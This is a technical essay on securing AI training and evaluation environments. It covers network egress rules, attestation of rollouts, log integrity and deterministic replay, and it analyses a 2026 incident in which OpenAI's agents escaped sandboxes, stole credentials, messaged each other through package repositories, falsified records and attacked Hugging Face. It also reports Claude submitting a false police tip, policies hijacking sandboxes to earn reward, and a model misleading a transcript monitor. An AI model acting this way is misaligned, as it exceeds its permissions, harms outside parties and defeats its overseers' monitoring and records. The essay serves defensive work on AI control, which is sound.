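Before adding a service to an allowlist, an engineer should therefore find out whether it will fetch an address that a client names, run code that a client sends, or store something that others can read. If it does any of these, the engineer can switch the feature off or put the service under the same network rules as its least trusted client. This is rarely possible with public websites, because the developer doesn't control them. Services that the developer runs are easier to restrict, which is a reason to use a few internal proxies instead of a long list of outside addresses.

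### OpenAI's two network layers

OpenAI says its old network rules were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and contact with prohibited sites, and to track what models did on the network.

After blocking all outbound traffic from its research containers on 20 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the container service and deleted the private links between the containers and its web cache.

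The permanent design gives high-risk code one layer of network controls at the sandbox and another across the cluster, with gateways and an independent firewall enforcing the list of approved destinations. OpenAI is also adding controls that prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. These controls follow a recent incident in which agents with stolen cloud credentials created load balancers that could have exposed internal systems to the internet.

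Two layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If each layer independently missed one attempt in a thousand, both would miss about one in a million. But if engineers generate both sets of rules from the same file, or one stolen credential can change both, a single failure can open both layers. A second layer also doesn't help when both allow traffic through the same faulty proxy, so it would not have stopped the agents in July from going through Artifactory. OpenAI's plan to isolate, restrict or replace such services matters at least as much as the extra layer.

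High-risk workloads can now read the web only if a specific workflow needs it, and only through a cached service that returns stored copies of pages. A request for a stored page doesn't have to leave OpenAI's network. This is stricter than the old web cache, which forwarded requests that changed things on other people's websites.

OpenAI also plans to test these controls regularly with automated programs and its own models. Repeated tests can catch a change that someone makes hours into a rollout, whereas a startup test like Arctic-SWE's catches a rule that is already wrong when the rollout begins.

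### Whether to keep live web access

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. It was responding to incidents during tests and internal use in which Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) describes one of the forms, a false tip about unsolved murders that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police site.

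These models had permission to use the web, so they could affect people outside the company by submitting an ordinary form, without breaking out of a sandbox. A rule against submitting forms would have helped, but an allowlist of destinations would not have if it included the police site.

The case for live access is that some skills depend on it. A model that researches current events, for example, has to find pages that appeared this week. Recorded pages and simulated services cover part of this need, but a developer has to build them and they soon go stale. OpenAI's stated reason for its original rules was that some workloads needed to browse or install packages.

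OpenAI still lets some research workloads fetch live pages, but not high-risk or untrusted ones. Each case needs approval, and the workload must use the cached service under the same security controls. Monitoring systems also check approved connections for intrusions, stolen data and unusual traffic volumes.

The argument for live web access is stronger in training than in evaluation, because a policy can't learn from pages it never sees, while an evaluation on stored pages still measures most research skills. Live access is also more dangerous in training, because a reward can reinforce misuse of a website.

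Much of this conflict disappears if the developer separates reading web pages from acting on them. Research tasks need current pages, but they seldom require the model to submit a form, log in or upload a file. Tasks that do can use a simulated site. Reading still has risks, because the address of a requested page can carry data out and the page can contain instructions that mislead the model. But both risks are easier to limit than the effects of arbitrary actions on other people's websites.

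### Two sample egress policies

The table gives complete network rules for two imaginary training tasks. In the coding task, the policy upgrades a small website to a newer version of Django and has to install packages itself. In the research task, the policy finds out which European cities opened tram lines this year and what each line cost. The numerical limits are illustrative.

| Rule | Coding task | Web research task |
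|---|---|---|
| Default | Block all traffic in both directions, for old and new internet addresses | The same |
| Allowed destination | The run's package proxy, on one port | An internal reading service, on one port |
| What that service can contact | Nothing | 300 approved websites; it answers from stored pages where it can |
| Allowed requests | Download a listed file | Search stored pages; read a page; no forms, logins or uploads |
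| Credential | One per rollout, for downloads only | One per rollout, for reading only |
| Limits per rollout | 500 requests and 2 GB | 100 live pages and 50 MB; page addresses of at most 200 characters |
| Name lookups | None; the platform supplies the proxy's address | Only the reading service may make them |
| Inbound connections | Only from the training job, with a token for each sandbox | The same |
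| Grading | Fresh sandbox with the test packages installed and no network | Grader uses the answer and saved copies of the pages, with no network |
| Startup test | Public sites, outside name lookups and metadata servers must not answer; the proxy must | The same, and the reading service must refuse an unapproved site |
| If the test fails or a rule is missing | Do not start; record an environment fault and give no reward | The same |
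| Enforcement | A filter on the host and a separate firewall | The same, with a second firewall rule for the reading service |
| Who can change the rules | Two engineers together; no account that a sandbox or training job can use | The same, with a security reviewer's approval that expires with the run |
| Logs | Every request and refusal, stored outside the sandbox | The same, with a copy of each page |

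The research task's limits of 100 live pages and 200 characters per address mean that the policy could leak at most 20,000 characters in page addresses during a rollout, or about ten pages of text. The sandbox should therefore contain nothing that would do harm if that much of it leaked, such as a credential.

The approved websites must not include services that fetch other pages, run code or publish what visitors send. This excludes translation sites, screenshot services and most sites that host code. The reading service should also keep the live pages from each rollout separate, because a shared cache would let one rollout detect what another had read. Without a shared cache, eight attempts at the same task may request the same page eight times, so the service needs a limit on how often it contacts each site.

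For a model with strong hacking skills, the developer would remove access to the 300 live sites and leave only the stored pages, as OpenAI does for high-risk workloads. The model could then answer the question about tram lines only if the developer had saved the relevant pages recently enough.

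## 2025 to 2026: proving that an environment was not tampered with

Amazon's six test pods carried a label marking them as cut off from the internet, and all six could reach it. A trainer faces a similar problem with every rollout. It receives a transcript and a reward from machines that ran untrusted code, and neither shows whether the environment was the intended one. In 2025 and 2026 researchers built systems that attach evidence to such reports, often by adapting methods for attesting software builds.

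### Four claims about a rollout

The statement that nobody tampered with an environment combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox started from the image that engineers reviewed | Signed provenance with the image's digest | A compromised host that starts something else |
| The machine booted the expected software | Measurements signed by a security chip or processor | Anything that happens after boot |
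| Nothing altered the environment or grader during the rollout | Monitoring outside the policy's control; grading in a fresh sandbox | Changes that the monitor doesn't cover |
| The recorded rollout is the one that earned the reward | A log written outside the sandbox and chained by hashes | Actions that nobody logged |

When OpenAI's agents stored their own image under a trusted name, a machine that ran it could still have booted correctly. If a policy edits a grader halfway through a rollout, the image's provenance and the boot measurement both remain valid.

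### Measured boot and confidential computing

The platform checks an image's signed provenance before starting a sandbox. Software on the host machine runs this check, so an intruder who controls the host can skip it.

Measured boot provides evidence about the host's software. It uses a security chip, usually a trusted platform module (TPM).

1. When the machine starts, its first piece of firmware computes a digest *m* of the next piece of software and sends it to the chip before running that software.
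2. The chip updates a register *R* with a hash function *H*: *R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old), *m*).
3. Each piece of software does the same for the next, from the firmware to the kernel.
4. A verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the value in the register.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the one that approved software produces.

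Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so malware that loads late can't erase the measurements made before it loaded. The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old report.

A virtual machine usually has a virtual TPM supplied by the hypervisor, so anyone who controls the hypervisor could make the TPM report false values. With confidential computing, a verifier no longer has to trust the hypervisor. Processors with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. The processor also measures the software that the virtual machine starts with and signs a report of the measurement, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Sending this report to a verifier elsewhere is called remote attestation.

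The report has a field that software in the virtual machine can fill. Arko and Asad's build system, Kettle, stores the digest of a build's provenance record there, so the hardware's signature also covers the record. A training platform could do the same with the record of a rollout.

Nvidia's recent data centre GPUs also have a confidential mode. The GPU measures its own firmware and signs a report, which the confidential virtual machine checks before sending data to the GPU over an encrypted connection. Most coding sandboxes need no GPU, so this mode matters mainly for the servers that run and train the policy. The report gives no evidence about the task, its files or its tests.

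### SLSA's build environment track

SLSA's build levels take the build platform's machines on trust. SLSA's *Build Environment track* adds separate levels for those machines.

Level 1 requires the platform to verify signed provenance for a worker's starting image before each start. This protects the image between the builder and the platform, and would have exposed the image that OpenAI's agents substituted.

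At Level 2, each new worker must also produce a boot measurement and a signed statement that ties the measurement to one build. Otherwise, an intruder could present a clean machine's report for a build that ran elsewhere. Level 2 also protects against someone with stolen administrator credentials for the build platform, provided the image contains no remote maintenance tools. It still relies on the cloud provider, which supplies the virtual TPM.

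Level 3 requires hardware support such as confidential computing, so that a compromised administrator at the cloud provider can't alter the build unnoticed. It doesn't require protection against physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. SLSA may add a Level 4 for hardware-backed checks during the build.

SLSA labels the track a working draft, separate from version 1.2 of its specification, and parts of it are unfinished. The draft would also need changes for training. It places the program that requests the boot report inside the worker and assumes that the image's software is trustworthy. SLSA warns that malicious software with high privileges in the worker might get around the protections. Many policies have root access in their sandboxes, so a training platform should run the program that requests the report outside the sandbox.

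### Attestable Builds and its overhead

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by putting a sandbox inside a confidential environment. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a form of confidential computing that relies on Amazon's own hardware.

1. The host starts a fresh confidential environment from a public image.
2. An observer program in that environment starts an inner sandbox.
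3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash to the observer. The observer accepts this hash only once, before any of the project's code runs.
4. The build runs in the sandbox. From this point, the observer treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished program.
6. The hardware signs a document with the measurement of the image, the source hash and the output hash. The host publishes the document in a log that nobody can edit undetected.

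The inner sandbox is necessary because the hardware's guarantees stop at boot. The processor protects the virtual machine from the host, but it can't protect the observer from other programs in the same virtual machine.

Most of these steps would work for a rollout. The observer would record the task image and network rules before the policy's first command, then the final files after the last one. Step 5 would have to change because the test result must come from a separate grader, not the policy's sandbox.

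Hugenroth and colleagues measured 42 seconds of extra start-up time and builds that took about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with hardened sandboxes. They built large projects such as the Clang compiler without changing the source. For a build that takes an hour, this overhead is modest. At DeepSeek's rate of 3 million sandboxes a day, a separate confidential environment for each would add

3,000,000 × 42 s = 126,000,000 s = 35,000 sandbox-hours a day.

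Preparing environments in advance would hide much of the delay but would still take machine time. Starting one confidential virtual machine and running many rollouts in sandboxes inside it would need less. DeepSeek already groups its containers in large virtual machines, so a similar platform would need a few attestations per host instead of thousands. However, a policy that took over the shared virtual machine could falsify the records of every rollout in it, unless the observer ran elsewhere.

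### Monitoring changes after boot

A policy has to change files to do its task, so the platform can't require the final disk to match the original image. The platform can list files that the policy must not touch and compare their digests before and after the task. That comparison would miss a file that someone changed and then restored, as the SolarWinds malware did.

A monitor in the kernel can record such changes as they happen. In *Full Trust Alchemist*, Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) use Linux kernel hooks to include events after boot in a confidential virtual machine's attestation. They demonstrate the method on build pipelines and report low overhead. However, the evidence is only as reliable as the kernel that collects it, and some policies have crashed or escaped through kernel flaws.

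The revised SWE-Bench Pro grades the policy's patch in a fresh sandbox. This approach needs less monitoring because the platform can attest the new sandbox's image and host before it applies the patch.

*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) combines several of these measures in a working system. The policy can act only through channels that the system records. One program runs the policy's commands, a proxy answers its network requests without forwarding them, and a monitor reports each attempt to open a forbidden file. Before each command or request takes effect, the system signs it with a key that the policy can't reach. After each command, the system records the digest of every file in the workspace and stops any process the policy left running.

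When the rollout ends, a verifier with no network access computes the reward from the signed record, which includes the final state of the files and services. The verifier doesn't rely on the policy's own account of what it did. An invalid or incomplete record gets a reward of 0. The same record always produces the same reward, so anyone with a copy can recompute it.

Before releasing a task, Ghosh checks that honest solutions score 1 and scripted cheats score 0. The three published tasks come with 40 such cheats. In one task, Claude models had to replace a leaked key without opening other services' secrets. They opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts, which a grader that checked only the final state would have missed. When a version of the task restated the rule at the relevant step, they did so in 0 of 24 attempts.

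These results come from evaluations with few attempts, and Ghosh's company licenses further tasks commercially. The file monitor also runs in the policy's container, so a policy that gained root access could interfere with it. Still, the system shows that a grader can enforce rules about how the policy does the work, which tests on the final files can't do.

### Logs that the policy cannot rewrite

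*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' actions, gives a simple way to protect a log. Each entry has a hash computed from the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *entry*ᵢ).

If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 41. A person who can rewrite the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so operators need to store the newest hash elsewhere, such as in a public log or write-once storage. The hashes cover digests of the contents, so operators can delete old contents without breaking the chain. A developer could remove a leaked password from old rollout records and still prove when each action occurred.

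An intact chain can still be missing events. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded. The solution is to compare the log with one written by a different system. On a training platform, engineers could compare the recorded commands with the package proxy's list of requests. If the proxy received a request when no command was running, the policy may have left a process behind or found another way to run code.

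In the July incident, agents tried to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors.

### An attestation for one rollout

The table shows an attestation for the imaginary Django task whose image provenance appeared earlier. The control plane signs it after grading.

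| Field | Example | What the trainer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Run 12, task 17, attempt 3 of 8 | It requested this attempt and has received no other record for it |
| Random number | 93c4… | It issued this number for the attempt |
| Policy | Checkpoint e07b… | The weights match those it sent out |
| Image | 5e1f… | Valid provenance exists for this digest |
| Host | Hardware report with measurement b2d8… | The measurement is on the approved list |
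| Network rules | 40aa… | The rules match those declared for the task |
| Log | 64 entries, last hash c619… | Separate storage holds the same hash |
| Patch | 77f0… | The grader received the same patch |
| Grader | Image 1d3e… and its own hardware report | The grader is approved and ran in a fresh sandbox |
| Reward | 1 | The stored test results give the same reward |
| Signature | Control plane key, valid for one hour | The key was valid and nobody has revoked it |

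The hardware report should contain the random number and the digest of the image, so that an intruder can't combine one machine's report with another machine's rollout. The trainer runs all these checks before it uses the rollout. If any check fails, the trainer discards the rollout and leaves it out of the comparison with other attempts.

Suppose attempts 3 and 6 out of eight both earn a reward, but the patch recorded for attempt 3 differs from the one the grader received. If the trainer keeps all eight attempts, each success has an advantage of about 1.7. If it drops attempt 3, the mean reward of the other seven is 1/7 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so attempt 6 has an advantage of about 2.4. A false rejection therefore wastes one rollout and changes how strongly the trainer learns from the others.

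If every failure is discarded, a policy that can damage its own record could learn to do so whenever it is likely to fail the task. The same problem arises when reports of broken tasks have no effect on training. Ghosh's rule of scoring rollouts with damaged records 0 removes that incentive, but it also penalises the policy when a log server breaks down.

A developer could combine the two rules. The trainer would discard a rollout if the fault occurred before the policy's first command or on a machine the policy couldn't reach, and give a reward of 0 if the policy might have caused the fault. The trainer can apply this penalty even if the sandbox's log is unreliable, because the servers that generate the policy's text have their own copy of that text.

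### Stolen keys and physical attacks

A signature shows only that someone used the key. Someone who stole the control plane's key, as OpenAI's agents stole the package proxy's key, could sign an attestation for a rollout that never happened. A short validity period limits the damage, but only if separate storage records when each attestation arrived, because otherwise the thief can backdate new ones. Hugenroth and colleagues publish attestations in a log partly to expose such misuse, as Sigstore does.

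Confidential computing also depends on keys that the manufacturer puts inside the processor. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which requires physical access to a server. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they monitored the traffic between an Intel processor and its memory and recovered the key that signs attestations. This let them forge reports that passed verification even though the software had no hardware protection. They also showed that such forgeries undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential GPUs. Other researchers had published similar attacks on older types of memory a few weeks earlier.

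That same month, Hugenroth and colleagues had written that memory encryption typically resists this kind of probing. In 2026, Arko and Asad excluded physical attacks from the threats Kettle defends against.

These attacks require attaching a device to a circuit board, which neither a policy nor a remote intruder can do, so a developer can still use hardware reports to check its own machines. The reports are weaker evidence for an outside evaluator, because the developer or its cloud provider has the physical access needed to carry out the attack. The evaluator would also need some physical control, such as seals, cameras or machines at a site the developer doesn't run.

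### Rebuilding the image independently

Instead of trusting the machine that did the work, a second party can repeat it. For an image, the second party runs a reproducible build and checks that the result matches. Hardware attestation needs this step too, because a boot measurement is a number that can't be interpreted until someone shows which source code produces it.

Few projects make that possible. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of confidential computing. Only 27 supplied both source code and a measurement or program to compare it with. The researchers reproduced the measurement for ten, using unpublished information for three of them. About 91% of the deployments therefore required users to trust a measurement that outsiders couldn't trace to source code. Ten of the 12 developers interviewed said that reproducibility was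 not a priority or that they had not considered it.

Some obstacles were ordinary, such as timestamps in the program. Others arose because several organisations contributed parts and nobody controlled the whole build. Training images have the same problem when they combine a public base image, a vendor's task and a developer's tools.

The practice may be improving. *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) presents a proof of concept from Meta for a kernel that outsiders could rebuild. They could then compare its hash with the one that WhatsApp's confidential servers report. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on confidential hardware from several manufacturers. If the outputs match, only one of the manufacturers has to be trustworthy, and the user doesn't have to know which.

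### Replaying a rollout

Replaying a rollout requires the policy to produce the same text again. Recording the random seed isn't enough, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. Servers that run language models process many requests together, and the number of requests affects how they group the additions. A tiny difference in a sum can change one word of the output, and every later command may then be different.

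*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on SGLang, a widely used server program, changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems (2.5%). The answers were much shorter than a typical coding rollout.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a method for deterministic generation that made its tests about 60% slower. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. The team also ran reinforcement learning twice on an 8-billion-parameter model and got identical training curves. It recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

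The slowdown from exact replay had fallen sharply by late 2026. Detent fixes only the settings that would otherwise vary with the load, and leaves the fast calculation routines in place. Xin and colleagues replayed rollouts bit for bit on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Generating text took 3% longer than normal, and a whole training step took up to 18% longer.

Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, changed the arithmetic instead. When separate GPUs have to add partial results, their system, Unimatch, often converts the numbers to integers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order in which they are added. Each training step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as normal. The researchers report that earlier methods could reduce training throughput by up to 91%.

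Such methods can also prevent training from collapsing, which gives developers a reason to adopt them even if they never audit a rollout. The trainer and the text-generating servers normally compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, and these differences can ruin a run. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, ordinary training collapsed and the model's score on a maths competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. With Unimatch, the model kept improving for all 300 steps.

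An exact replay of the policy's text may still produce different sandbox outputs, because commands can print the time, a process number or files in a different order. An auditor can therefore check the policy and the sandbox separately. To check the policy, the auditor gives the recorded checkpoint the recorded outputs and confirms that it would have written the recorded commands. To check the sandbox, the auditor runs those commands in a fresh copy of the image and compares the outputs and the final grade with the recorded ones.

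*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) performs the second check by re-running every recorded action from the same starting seed and comparing the results exactly. Exact comparison suits a simulated environment, but a shell task would need rules for which differences to ignore.

An auditor with different hardware may not be able to reproduce the text exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares recorded text with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same seed, and allows for small numerical differences. This method could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It should therefore detect a server that ran the wrong weights, though it might miss a very small edit to them.

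As with repeated grading, a small sample is enough to expose widespread tampering. If an auditor replays a random 1% and tampering affects *n* rollouts, the chance of selecting at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

or about 95% for 300 rollouts. The developer has to commit to the records before the auditor chooses, for instance by handing over the last hash of each log. If exact replay is expensive, it can also cover part of the traffic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method called LLM-42 whose cost rises roughly with the share of requests that need to be deterministic.

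Replay can also verify a model's weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a small language model whose initial training anyone can repeat and check one step at a time, even on an ordinary computer. The developers published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. The most important calculations ran several times slower than usual, which contributed to a shorter training run and lower scores than a comparable model. The run involved no sandboxes or rollouts. For reinforcement learning, *Auditability Is Not One Property* proposes logging the checkpoint's hash before and after each update. If each entry also listed the attested rollouts behind the update, an auditor could trace a checkpoint to its environments.

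### Who would check the evidence

These attestations are most immediately useful to the developer, because its trainer can reject bad rollouts automatically. The developer can also keep its images, tasks and logs private. The weakness is that the same company writes the records, holds the keys and decides what counts as a failure.

An outside evaluator could check the developer's statements, but only if they are precise. Zhao defines an auditable claim as one that specifies a policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our environments are secure" does not meet this definition. A better claim would be that every rollout used for a certain checkpoint in November started from an image on a fixed list and received its reward from an approved grader. One counterexample would disprove this claim. To support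 it, the evaluator would also need evidence that the list of rollouts is complete. Without that evidence, the claim would remain undecided.

For their investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and read transcripts that OpenAI supplied. After they noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and provided a fuller set, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. Numbered, chained records with their latest hashes stored elsewhere would have let the investigators detect missing entries themselves.

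*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a system in which confidential hardware builds private software and publishes only digests and a signed report, so an outside verifier can check the build without receiving the source code or the program. A developer could use a similar method to show that it trained with the grader an evaluator had approved, without releasing the hidden tests.

Regulators have less to work with. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the Act's article on logging doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The article also concerns the finished system, so it wouldn't give a regulator records of the sandboxes where a developer trained the model.

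No large AI developer is widely known to publish attestations for its training rollouts. OpenAI's plan after the July incident does not include attestation of machines or rollouts. A developer could start by publishing the number of rollouts used to train each released model, the share with valid attestations and a single hash that commits it to the full set of records. Outsiders couldn't verify much from this information alone, but the hash would make it harder for the developer to change the records undetected before a later investigation.

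## 2026: detecting a compromised run and deciding what to do with its checkpoints

After a build compromise, a company revokes keys, rebuilds workers and withdraws the affected releases. OpenAI did much the same with the machines its agents had taken over. On 20 July 2026, its responders shut down six pods that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used as a message board. They also began rebuilding the whole cluster. Rebuilding it would not change the models, some of which had trained while the message board was open, so OpenAI also had to decide what to do with the weights.

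### Four warnings at OpenAI

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. This was the easiest time to act, because the "highly persistent" model that probably led the July attack did not start training until 11 June. In July, the people leading the security response still didn't know about the board.

On 27 June a security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find which services answer. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym hacking evaluation. They recognised that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI has not explained this advice. Hacking is expected in such an evaluation, so the staff may have taken the alert for a normal result.

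The third warning was the package server's outage. On 5 July, responders found signs of a break-in with administrator rights and repaired the server. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, and the company restarted them two days later. Repairing the server alone would have been a sound response if the intruder had come from outside.

The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* calls the handling of these alerts by far the most alarming of OpenAI's failures, because staff noticed the agents' communication more than once and let it continue. The criticism is fair, although the warnings look more connected in hindsight than they did to the separate teams that received them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but changed this to "should" in a blog post published the same day.

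Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its own role in the break-in, contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after accounts linked to the package server made unusual requests. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took control of the research cluster and replaced parts of the running evaluation with their own programs. A faster response to the alert could have prevented most of this damage.

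### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this reasoning along with the first model's commands and look for signs of cheating, data theft or sabotage. OpenAI already monitored many of its large training runs this way, but not the evaluations involved in the July attack. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

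When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued unless staff had a reason to stop it.

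Under this rule, an immediate page on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43. But responders would have needed to know what to pause, and OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt every run of a given type at once.

The pause rule depends on a low rate of false alarms. On a platform with 3 million rollouts a day, a monitor that wrongly raised a severe alert for one rollout in 100,000 would page staff 30 times a day, and checking each alert for half an hour would take 15 hours. Staff under that pressure may start dismissing real problems. Even in a slower process at Anthropic, where people review training environments flagged by automated monitors, the company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers dismissed some correct flags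 as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle something new.

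A model can also mislead a monitor with its reasoning. Anthropic tested its monitors on cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems during evaluations. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably, but the monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, which convinced the monitor that nobody could be harmed. A monitor should therefore also check facts that the model doesn't supply, such as whether a connection went to a public address.

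Training can make the reasoning less informative too. If a grader sees the chain of thought, the policy may learn to write reasoning that earns reward and to leave out its actual plans. Anthropic tries to avoid this but found that some of its runs had exposed the reasoning to the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* puts the share of faulty environments at 8% and argues that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have found the problem. The chance that 100 independent samples include at least one faulty case is

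1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

The auditor would still have to recognise the fault, but checking 100 samples is a small job compared with a training run.

### What the affected checkpoints may have learned

A tainted checkpoint is one trained partly on rollouts from a compromised environment. OpenAI's research model is an example, because it trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet. Probing of infrastructure increased during one of the runs that contributed to the model, and it was especially common when tools or internet access did not work as expected.

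OpenAI describes two rollouts that show how training rewarded this behaviour. In one, the policy had to recreate a software library and could test its version against a hidden original. It used a flaw in the test set-up to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. In the other, the policy had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social media site that had no option for setting the time. It found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take control of the sandbox, and changed the time directly. The grader rewarded this too.

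These examples show that training rewarded breaking into things, but not that the rewards caused the July attack. Anthropic's experiments of November 2025, summarised by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested whether rewarded cheating leads to other misbehaviour. Anthropic took models from pre-training through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its real training environments. Models that discovered how to cheat on these tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations.

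In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment closer to the July attack. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real environments. Anthropic knew that all 80 were open to cheating, because a model had cheated in them during an earlier run or a review had found the weakness. The researchers then tested the model in simulated hacking evaluations, where another language model produced the results of every command.

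One simulation copied the set-up of the Hugging Face incident. The trained model attacked its package manager, stole credentials for the cluster, tried to get the answers through Hugging Face and attempted to take over the grader. In another simulation, the model read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. The model checked that the target seemed real, then went ahead with the attack. The checkpoint the researchers had started from never made an unauthorised attack.

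The comparison with the starting checkpoint is good evidence that training on these environments caused the change, but it doesn't show how much cheating a normal run can contain before the same thing happens. All 80 environments in the experiment were exploitable. When Anthropic reviewed its regular environments in April, it flagged just over 10% of them, and some of those were broken rather than exploitable. The attacks in the experiment were also simulated. Even so, Qi and colleagues seem justified in tentatively concluding that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor for the summer's real incidents.

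The model appeared aligned whenever there was no clear grader and no reward to gain from misbehaving, which is the researchers' most troubling result for anyone judging a checkpoint. They found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Ordinary alignment tests would therefore have given little warning. A developer can find this kind of damage only by including tests with a visible grader, a task that can't be solved honestly and a tempting way to cheat.

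### Finding every copy and descendant

Two days after disclosing the attack, OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload that used the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Staff moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the original copies and began replacing the encryption keys. On 29 July they found another checkpoint from the same family still running with little traffic.

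OpenAI had missed that checkpoint for six days. A software company can find out from a registry who downloaded a bad release, but checkpoints are harder to trace because researchers often copy one, train it a little further and rename it. To find every copy, a developer needs a record of which checkpoint each one came from. A tainted model's behavior may also spread without anyone copying its weights, if developers use it to write training examples or environments or train a smaller model to imitate it. The records should therefore also link each checkpoint to any of its output that was later used in training.

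The following record for an imaginary checkpoint would let engineers search in both directions.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Hash e07b…, step 400 | Which exact weights are these? |
| Parent | Hash 22d9…, step 350 | Which earlier version did training start from? |
| Rollouts used | Signed list of 51,200 rollouts | Did a faulty environment contribute to this update? |
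| Shared services | Package proxy 12, with request logs | Could a rollout have read something another one left? |
| Reward settings | Grader versions and monitor penalties | What behaviour did the trainer reinforce? |
| Descendants | Two further-trained models | What else has to stop? |
| Output used in training | 9,000 examples and 300 environments | Where else could the behaviour have spread? |
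| Copies | Four storage locations and their keys | Has every copy been locked? |

OpenAI would have needed the field for shared services. Agents in one environment could read notes from another, so removing the environment where the first note appeared would not have removed the note's influence. Because many workloads used the same package credential, the server's logs may not have shown which rollout read each note.

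Searching old rollouts also takes considerable effort. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It found three, but the search missed some transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no further case of similar severity. A list of all rollouts, with the network access each one actually had, would have made the first search more reliable.

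### Roll back, retrain, correct or discard

| Option | Records needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to a clean checkpoint | When the fault first affected training, and a checkpoint from before then | The fault may have started earlier than engineers think |
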